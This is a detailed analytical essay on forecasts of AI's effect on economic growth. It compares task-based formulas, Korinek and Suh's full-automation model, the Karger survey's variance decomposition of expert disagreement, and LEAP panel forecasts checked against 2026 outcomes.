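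| Input | Where the figure comes from | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% of tasks exposed | A 2023 study of work that language models could speed up significantly | Ceiling, for AI as it then was |
| 23% of those profitable | A study of computer vision at current costs | Adoption speed |
| 27% of labour cost saved | The average of a 40% gain in one experiment and 14% in another | Quality, or how much AI helps with each task |
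| 57% labour share | Labour's share of the value of exposed work | None |

These inputs only loosely match the three parts of a forecast, which are when advanced AI arrives, how far it goes and how fast it spreads. The profitable share depends on cost, but a firm that could save money with AI may still take years to reorganise around it. The exposed share is a limit on what AI could do in 2023, not on what it will ever do. No input covers timing, so someone who expects AI to be able to do all office work by 2030 can't enter that date and can only raise the exposed share and the saving.

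### Ten times the growth from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and changed three of the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points a year |
| Share profitable | 23% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Labour share | 57% | 57% | 0.07 |
| Points of growth a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | |

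The exposed share is three times as high in Aghion and Bunel's version, which accounts for about half of the tenfold gap on a ratio scale. The profitable share accounts for about a third and the saving for the rest.

The two exposure estimates differ mostly because researchers measured exposure in different ways. Acemoglu's figure comes from research on the tasks within each job. Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from research on the abilities each job requires. It is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Half of the gap between the two forecasts is therefore a dispute about how to count the work that AI can already affect, and better measurement could settle it without waiting ten years.

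The profitable share of exposed tasks involves a forecast, because holding it at 23% for a decade assumes that AI will not become any cheaper to run. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, AI would be profitable in about half of exposed tasks after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, it would be profitable in about 80%.

The estimated labour saving depends on which experiments are included. Acemoglu left out a study in which programmers gained 56%, because he judged its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also appear to have used the 25% that customer service workers gained after a few months, while Acemoglu's average uses the 14% those workers gained in the first month.

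Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year to productivity growth, using the lowest and then the highest figure for every input. Summaries of their paper often give an upper figure of 1.3, which comes from a different method. European productivity growth rose by 1.3 points during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and US growth rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the late 1990s, so they suppose that AI might do the same. This method gives a total without breaking it into inputs, so if AI adds less than electricity did, the comparison won't show whether the technology was weak or adoption was slow.

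### Why the formula cannot reach 18%

If AI could do every task, every firm found it profitable to use, and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would still give only 57% extra growth over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. It adds up the savings on a list of tasks, so the extra growth ends once firms have made those savings.

In Korinek and Suh's model, growth can continue because machines can fully replace workers. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do every task, each extra machine adds as much output as the last, and part of that output can be used to build more machines.

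The 18% follows from a few assumptions about capital and saving. A dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and loses 10 cents to wear, so the return is 40%. The Ramsey Rule, which economists use to build discount rates, ties that return to growth. With pure time preference at 4% and η at 2,

40% = 4% + 2 × 18%.

None of these numbers describes AI. If a dollar of machines produced 40 cents a year, growth would settle at 13%. The pace of AI progress determines when the economy reaches the fast rate, but not what that rate is.

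Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. AGI here means AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so never all of them | Growth of about 2% a year, wages rise |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18%, wages collapse shortly before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | The same, with wages collapsing after about 3 years |
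| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of hard ones | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The business-as-usual and AGI scenarios differ on whether some tasks will always be too complex for machines. The two AGI scenarios differ on timing. Their timelines of 5 and 20 years come from a range that one AI researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, gave in May 2023. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) likewise names task complexity and the speed of AI progress as the critical factors. The model doesn't treat adoption speed separately, because its firms switch to machines as soon as that is profitable. Society can still choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these would keep wages growing.

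The 18% does not include any effect from automated research. Korinek and Suh add it in an extension, where it can make growth accelerate without limit. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing such models, distinguish capital that can "self-replicate" by producing goods without workers from capital that can also "self-improve" through research. In another of Korinek and Suh's extensions, growth eventually stops if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals.

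### Modest and extreme forecasts in one model

Inputs from different models are not comparable even when they have the same name. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh's model starts with machines already doing 61% of tasks, a figure they chose to match labour's present share of income. Neither number would make sense in the other model.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, put low and high forecasts into one model. Its approximate formula for productivity has the same form as Acemoglu's. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030, firms use it in 40% of the cases where those tasks arise, and each use cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. With a labour share of 60%,

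0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

so productivity is about 3% higher.

The share of tasks affected and the share of uses each follow a logistic curve, like the one that described forecasters A and B. Each curve has its own ceiling, midpoint and steepness. A user of the model can therefore assume both that AI will soon be able to help with most office tasks and that firms will take twenty years to use it. Acemoglu's formula cannot represent this combination.

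GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the middle one and 32% higher in the extreme one. The middle scenario's GDP gain is more than twice its productivity gain, mainly because automation leads firms to invest in more capital, which also raises output. Two forecasters who agree on every input could therefore publish quite different numbers if one reports productivity and the other GDP.

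In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Most of this growth comes from AI spreading quickly through a limited set of tasks, and it would fade as the two curves flattened, whereas Korinek and Suh's similar rate of 18% is permanent.

Faster research adds little in any scenario, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 even in the extreme case, because physical work still limits research and new ideas take decades to build on one another. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is why it stops at 2030.

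The researchers also asked 10,980 US adults about the inputs separately, including when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it and how large the gains would be. The median answers gave a result close to the middle scenario. Most people may not expect that scenario, though, because views varied widely and perhaps no one holds the median view on every question.

Splitting the forecasts into their inputs makes them comparable, but it will take time to tell which is most accurate. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects seen so far fit both the modest scenario and the start of the extreme one.

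Shenk suggests watching the inputs to growth forecasts instead of GDP. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, AI is probably taking over easy tasks and failing at hard ones, as Acemoglu expects. If AI spreads through heavily regulated work such as health care, rules and liability slow it less than sceptics think. If patents start to rise with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers, AI may be automating research. These signs would appear before a change in the growth rate. However, wages move for many reasons, and AI may be able to do hard tasks in 2032 that it can't do in 2027.

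### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten of them put AI's contribution to growth at 1.5 percentage points a year or less, and two put it at 2.5 and 2.8. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch's GATE model.

Cunningham argues that the forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about what a given AI would do to the economy. His *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) criticizes Acemoglu, as well as Aghion and Bunel, for effectively assuming that AI will not improve. The criticism is fair to Acemoglu. Aghion and Bunel assume AI will become cheaper, which is why their profitable share is 50%, but their other inputs describe the tools of 2023.

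The best evidence for Cunningham's view is that Korinek co-wrote papers at both ends of the list. The forecast of 2.8 points assumes that AI makes office workers 30% more productive and speeds up innovation somewhat. The figure of 18 points, from Korinek's paper with Suh, assumes AI that can do everything. The two papers also differ in their economics, but that is because they assume such different AI.

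The forecasts in the list are hard to compare directly. GATE's figure is for the whole world, others are for Europe and most are for the United States. Some rows give productivity and others GDP. Korinek and Suh's 18% is a total growth rate, although the column is for extra growth, and it applies only after machines can do everything. The oldest forecasts also appeared two and a half years before the newest, which is a long gap given how quickly AI changes.

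The low forecasts are not independent. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same 23% profitable share as Acemoglu, so three of the fourteen rows rest partly on one study of computer vision. The Bank for International Settlements took its main productivity assumption from earlier forecasts on the list. The highest figure is not anyone's forecast. Erdil, GATE's lead author, wrote that he did not expect 30% growth over the next ten years, partly because he expected it to take longer and partly because he doubted the model.

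Some of Cunningham's other evidence points against his view. He notes that in October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. If the same people held both views, they accepted powerful AI but doubted its economic effects, which is a disagreement about economics. Cunningham replies that the average could look smooth because forecasters expect dramatic change at different dates, or disagree about whether it will happen at all.

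Low and high published forecasts usually differ in both the AI they assume and the economic model they use, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from each. To separate the two, forecasters have to assume the same AI and then predict economic growth. When Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to do this, most of the disagreement remained.

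## A survey that fixed the pace of AI progress and asked about the economy

Karger and colleagues wanted to find out whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics. They described three scenarios for 2030 that differ in what AI can do, and asked forecasters how likely each scenario was and how the US economy would fare in it. If forecasters disagree mostly about AI, their economic forecasts should be similar when they assume the same scenario.

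The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, but only 3% of the 4,866 invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This changed some results noticeably. For example, it lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

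### Three versions of 2030

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Speeds up work on, for example, solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Nearly all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do the dishes in any US home at human speed | Handle household chores anywhere in the world, better than most people |
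| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

In the scenarios, an AI system counts as having an ability only if it is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The system doesn't have to be in use, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. The scenarios therefore fix part of the timing question but leave the speed of adoption open.

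Economists' estimates varied considerably around the averages. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, and the middle half of economists gave it between 6.7% and 20%. For slow progress, the middle half ranged from 16.8% to 60%.

Respondents forecast AI progress indirectly, by estimating how likely a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would be to choose each scenario most often. The question included an earlier group of 361 experts' forecasts of such a panel's choice, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The economists' 47.4% for moderate is almost the same as the figure they had just read, so seeing the earlier forecasts may have made their answers more alike, although their other two figures differ from the earlier ones.

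### Large changes in AI, small changes in growth

The table shows median forecasts of average yearly growth in US GDP. Growth over the five years before the survey was 2.4%.

| Group and period | Overall | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
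| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is above most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%. Growth of 3.5% would be unusual but not new, as Karger and colleagues note that the United States last exceeded it over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do.

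The economists' most common reason for expecting so little extra growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

Jobs and wealth change more than growth does. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. AI would account for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, and causes such as ageing would account for the rest. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of wealth, a share last seen in 1939. The unemployment rate would be only 6%, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

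One question about adoption asked what share of working hours would involve help from generative AI. The 2024 estimate was 3.35%. For 2030, the median economist expected 8% if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid. For 2050, assuming rapid progress by 2030, economists expected 62%, AI experts 60% and superforecasters 33%, although all three groups started from the same description of AI in 2030. AI Impacts' surveys lacked this kind of question.

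The survey also covered policy, on which the public and economists differed far more than on growth. The public's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4%, almost the same as the economists'. But 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them supported.

### Splitting the spread into four parts

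Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the spread in the forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. They measured spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from different sources add up to the total.

For the main questions, respondents gave medians and 10th and 90th percentiles, both overall and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then worked out what those answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios, which the calculation treats as one.

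The paper's appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters, here called X and Y. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

| | Chance of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Y | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Imagine picking X or Y at random and then letting that person's probabilities choose the scenario. Rapid comes up 25% of the time. When it does, the forecaster is X in 80% of cases, because X thinks rapid progress four times as likely as Y does. Average growth is then

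0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%.

When rapid does not come up, the forecaster is X in 40% of cases, and average growth is

0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.

The scenarios are 5.36 points apart, so the variance between them is

0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39.

The rest of the variance lies within the scenarios. X and Y are each unsure about growth even when they know the scenario, which contributes

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

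They also expect different growth in the same scenario, which adds 0.19, for a total of 6.05. The variance between scenarios is 89% of that total.

Most of that 89% is not disagreement, because neither X nor Y knows which scenario will come. X's uncertainty about it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and Y's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which average 0.165. Multiplied by 5.36², this gives 4.74, or 78% of the total. Only the difference between 40% and 10% is disagreement about AI. Each figure lies 15 points from their average, so the contribution is

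0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65,

or 11% of the total. That is still more than three times the 3% that comes from their different growth forecasts for the same scenario. X and Y therefore disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham believes real forecasters do. If Y adopted X's probabilities, the gap between their overall growth forecasts would fall from 1.64 points to 0.56. If Y instead adopted X's growth forecasts for each scenario, the gap would rise to 1.8.

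### What the forecasters disagreed about

The real forecasts have almost the opposite pattern.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, GDP growth to 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, GDP growth to 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
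| Economists, workforce participation in 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Economists, workforce participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, workforce participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for by far the largest part of the variation in forecasts of growth to 2030. Of the disagreement between economists, 98% is about growth within a given scenario for AI progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress.

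Summaries of the study have sometimes confused uncertainty with disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a thread on the results that describes the 5.2% of variance between scenarios as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities". Almost all of that 5.2% reflects individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will occur. The share due to disagreement is 0.3%, which fits the study's conclusion even better than 5.2% would.

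### Why the AI share had to be small

The example with X and Y shows how the method measures disagreement about AI:

variance from disagreement about the scenario = (gap in growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the forecasters' probabilities)

If X and Y kept their probabilities of 40% and 10% but growth differed by only one point between the scenarios, their disagreement about AI would contribute 0.02 instead of 0.65, though they would disagree about AI as much as before. If growth were the same in both scenarios, the contribution would be zero, even if X were certain of rapid progress and Y were certain it would not happen.

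The economists are close to the one-point case. The total variance of their growth forecasts to 2030 is 2.23, and 5.1% of it, or 0.114, lies between scenarios. With a 14% chance of rapid progress,

gap² = 0.114 / (0.14 × 0.86) = 0.95,

so the gap is just under one point. The disagreement within scenarios contributes 16.1% of 2.23, or 0.36. Now suppose the economists had disagreed about AI as much as possible, with half of them certain of rapid progress and half certain it would not come. The variance of their probabilities would be 0.25, and their disagreement about AI would contribute

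0.25 × 0.95 = 0.24.

That is still less than 0.36. With a gap this small, disagreement about the scenarios could not have been the larger part, whatever probabilities the economists had given.

The same holds more strongly for workforce participation in 2050. The scenarios differ by about 3.7 points, so disagreement about AI can contribute at most 3.5, compared with 18 from disagreement within scenarios.

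The 0.3% shows how little these economists' growth forecasts depend on which AI scenario occurs, not how much they disagree about AI. Learning which scenario was coming would do little to settle their dispute about growth.

The wording of the growth question also kept the gap small. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, so it ends about a year earlier. Someone who expected a boom as soon as AI surpassed people at most tasks could still have forecast ordinary growth for this period.

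### Is the dispute about AI after all?

Cunningham argues that forecasters would largely agree about the economy if they agreed about the AI. The survey gives direct evidence against this that does not depend on the variance calculation. AI experts and economists read the same description of AI in 2030 and were asked to assume rapid progress. The middle half of the AI experts' growth forecasts for the late 2040s ranged from 3.1% to 10%, and the middle half of the economists' ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%.

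The economists' growth forecasts also differed little by how likely they thought rapid AI progress was. Those who gave it an above-median probability had a median growth forecast to 2030 of 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the more optimistic group forecast 3.3% and the other group 3.5%.

In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18% once machines can do everything. The median economist, after reading about AI that outdoes people at most cognitive and physical tasks, forecast 3.5%. Some of that gap comes from the difference between "most" and "everything", but much of it must reflect different views about adoption and bottlenecks.

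Still, Cunningham's claim is about a wider dispute than the one within this sample, because few respondents came near the highest published forecasts on his list. Even when they assumed rapid progress, only 16 of 66 economists and 17 of 47 AI experts forecast growth of 5% or more to 2030. The variance calculation also capped growth forecasts at 10%, and the top tenth of the AI experts' combined forecast reached that cap.

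The date of advanced AI's arrival matters much more among people who think AI could transform the economy. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress is about eight percentage points. If they had expected rapid progress to add about seven percentage points to growth instead of one, that modest disagreement about AI would have contributed as much as their present disagreement about growth within scenarios. They would probably also have disagreed more about growth within scenarios, so seven points is a rough minimum. The result therefore applies better to mainstream economists than to an argument between an economist and someone at an AI company.

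Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, replied to the study in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The post reports the blogger's answers to equivalent questions in another survey in February 2026, which were 49% for rapid progress, 48% for moderate and 3% for slow, with median growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. No other superforecaster gave rapid progress such a high probability. The blogger finds it plausible that different views of how fast AI spreads explain the disagreement with the median participant about 2030, which supports the study's conclusion for that date.

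Bayesian Investor's main complaint is about who took part. Karger and colleagues invited about 2,200 people from AI companies, a figure that counts some people more than once, and 30 finished the survey. Bayesian Investor suspects that the company employees who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey, and would have expected typical AI experts to forecast five or ten times as much growth by 2050. We can't test this suspicion with the survey because nobody knows what the other invitees think.

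Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasts were also moderate because respondents stayed too close to the historical data shown beside each question. A chart showing growth between roughly 0% and 5% since 1980 can make 10% growth seem absurd, even for a world unlike anything on the chart. Hiding the chart from a random half of respondents could test this explanation.

### What the scenarios left open

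The scenarios specify AI progress only up to the end of 2030, so respondents forecasting 2050 had to make their own assumptions about nearly twenty more years. Two economists who both assume slow progress to 2030 might expect AI to stall after that or to overtake people by 2035. If their workforce forecasts differed for that reason, the calculation would count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The blogger Bayesian Investor, for example, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The 39.7% for workforce participation in 2050 therefore mixes views about economics with views about when AI advances after 2030 and how far it goes, and the survey cannot separate them.

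Each scenario also combines several abilities, including research, software, creative work and robotics. Karger and colleagues admit that two people who assumed rapid progress might have pictured different AI, which would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect was small, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But if many respondents left robots out of the rapid scenario, their growth forecasts are for a milder scenario than the one described.

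AI progress is already departing from the combinations of abilities that the scenarios describe. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and human-run laboratories make nearly all the breakthroughs. Todd's finding that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026 fits that description badly, but it is no evidence about whether a robot can unload a dishwasher. A panel in 2030 may have to choose a single scenario for a world that matches one in mathematics and another in household robotics.

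A further bundle comes from the calculation itself, which treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Economists disagreed most about the balance between those two, and the method counts all of that disagreement as being about growth within a scenario. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios to 2030 are 0.6 points apart. If the economists' probabilities for slow rather than moderate progress have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the hidden disagreement about AI contributes

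0.6² × 0.3² = 0.03,

or about 1.5% of the total variance. Moving it to the other side changes the split from 16.1% and 0.3% to about 14.6% and 1.8%. Disagreement about AI becomes six times as large and remains much the smaller part.

Some of the disagreement within scenarios may have nothing to do with AI. Economists differ about immigration, debt and trade wars, so they would give different growth forecasts even if AI stopped improving. Of the 16.1%, 10.5 percentage points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where AI matters less. Subtracting each person's forecast for slow progress from their forecast for rapid progress would better isolate their views about AI, because their views about everything else would mostly cancel out.

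Economists disagree more when AI is more capable. The published shares imply that their growth forecasts to 2030 have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.5 in the other two combined. This supports the conclusion that economists disagree about what powerful AI would do, although their probabilities give the rapid scenario only a seventh of the total weight.

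### Answers that contradicted themselves

Karger and colleagues had to leave out some answers because no consistent set of beliefs could produce them. Suppose a forecaster expects overall growth of 3%, give or take one point, but also gives a 30% chance of rapid progress and expects 6% growth if it happens. Growth in the other scenarios must then average 1.7%, and the difference between the scenarios alone creates a variance of

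0.3 × 0.7 × (6 − 1.7)² = 3.9.

The forecaster's stated overall variance is only 1, so the two statements can't both be right. Part of the inconsistency may come from the curves fitted to people's answers rather than from their beliefs.

Among economists, this happened to 11% to 21% of answers, depending on the question, according to the paper's main text, but 6% to 16% according to an appendix table. In the table, the share is 7% for growth to 2030 and 8% for workforce participation in 2050. Other groups lost a larger share of answers on growth to 2030, with 17% for superforecasters, 22% for AI experts and 38% for the public. But superforecasters lost a smaller share than economists on every 2050 question, including workforce participation, where they lost 5%.

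Leaving these answers out is reasonable, but it probably favors the study's conclusion. The check is most likely to exclude people who think rapid progress is fairly likely and expect it to change growth a lot, because their growth forecasts differ too much between scenarios to fit a narrow overall forecast. The pace of AI matters most for these people's forecasts. The effect on the economists' 2030 result is probably modest because few of them failed the check, but it could be larger for the AI experts.

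In a separate check, Karger and colleagues invited experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd to revise them. They then discarded any set of answers whose overall forecast fell outside the range of its three scenario forecasts. Together, these steps lowered the economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

### The same questions in February 2026

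In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, asked its own members a shorter version of the questions. Karger and colleagues compare the two samples. The table gives the medians for economists, and the panel had 54 of them.

| Economists' median forecast | Original survey | February panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
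| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Workforce participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, if rapid | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same. This looks like further evidence that views about AI hardly affect views about the economy. But the arithmetic predicts no visible change for 2030. Suppose an economist takes 15 points of probability away from slow progress and gives 10 to rapid and 5 to moderate. With the original survey's growth forecasts, overall growth to 2030 rises by

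0.10 × (3.3 − 2.0) + 0.05 × (2.6 − 2.0) = 0.16 points.

The middle half of the answers runs from 2% to 3%, so nobody could detect a change that small. The comparison therefore confirms that economists see only a small gap between the scenarios, but adds little independent evidence about why they disagree.

The doubling may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the two samples contain different people. The panel's economists specialise in AI, whereas most of those in the original survey work on growth and technology more broadly. The panel also answered in February and early March, up to five months after the first respondents to the original survey, so news about AI may have played a part. The public's median for rapid progress barely differed between the two, at 19% and 20%.

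### What the forecasts can settle

Karger and colleagues plan to check whose predictions prove most accurate. By early 2031, a panel of experts should be able to say which of the three scenarios came closest, if its members can agree. The forecasts for the other two scenarios will then be impossible to score.

Actual growth will be weak evidence about which economists had the better view of the economy, because each is so unsure of their own forecast. The middle half of their forecasts for growth to 2030 runs from 2% to 3%. The published shares imply that, outside the rapid scenario, a typical economist has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points around such a forecast. If growth turns out to be exactly 3%, the likelihood ratio in favor of an economist who forecast 3% over one who forecast 2% is only about 1.4, less than the factor of two that separated Yudkowsky and Christiano after the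 olympiad.

The question about working hours may be more revealing. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 8% of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid, a threefold difference that can be checked every year by surveying workers. AI use also links capability to growth. If AI reaches the rapid scenario and its use stays near 8%, forecasters who expected slow adoption will have been right. If use passes 24% and growth stays at 2.5%, slow adoption was not what held growth back, and economists will have to explain why heavy use added little output.

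## Monthly panel forecasts checked against 2026

Some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the monthly survey that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, can already be checked, while Karger and colleagues' own main forecasts can't be scored until about 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. According to Murphy and colleagues, it had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

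Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the Institute publishes in advance how it will score each one. Experts earn $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. Separate questions cover the inputs to AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, and its effects on society. On adoption, for example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024.

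Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. In Karger and colleagues' survey, disagreement made up only about 16% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts to 2030. Experts therefore seem to disagree more about AI itself than about growth, although the two studies used different percentiles to measure each person's uncertainty.

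The disagreement is not between professions. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's launch post, reports statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert. That is 7.8%, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers extra weight, which barely changed the results. Weighting doesn't account for what the people who declined would have said. Bayesian Investor made the same complaint about the economists' survey.

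### Forecasting what a panel will say

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to the end of 2030, similar to those in Karger and colleagues' survey. They forecast what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

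The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these are different quantities. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, the panellist expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, expects 15% to say so anyway. The right forecast of the panel's vote is then

0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%,

which is more than twice the panellist's own probability. Someone who thought rapid progress impossible could also answer 22%, by expecting that share of the panel to misjudge it. The best answer even depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the Institute penalises the square of the error, which makes the average of 22% the best answer. If it penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 15%, the likelier of the two votes.

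The Institute corrected its paper and launch post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not show how respondents understood the question when they answered it. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and the researchers themselves had described it in three different ways. The 23% is therefore poor evidence about when experts expect advanced AI.

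The Institute asked indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a result that researchers can score. Karger and colleagues kept the vote but asked for the chance that each scenario would win it, which is at least a probability. titotal recommends also asking people for their own probability for each scenario, to separate their beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

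Summaries of later waves have drawn objections too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the description of superforecasters' views in Wave 5 as "bullish" and argues that the Institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment supplied LEAP's superforecasters and promotes their work, so it has an interest in how people see them.

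### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares forecasts with what had happened by autumn 2026. Most of the outcomes come from Todd. The forecasts for the first three measures are the median expert's, the revenue forecast comes from superforecasters, and the other two are what most forecasters expected.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Over 4 years |
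| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 | About 5 years |
| Software task length at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | Nearly reached with over 7 months left |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | About 14 months |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
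| US growth and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet | On time |

The 14-month figure for working hours assumes that the panel expected steady proportional growth from 4% in 2025 to its median of 18% in 2030. On that path, the share would have reached 5.7% in early 2027.

### Mathematics, programming and long tasks

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Just under a quarter of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and the public's median forecast was 50%. A model has already scored 94%, and the 2030 result cannot be lower because it is the highest score any model has achieved.

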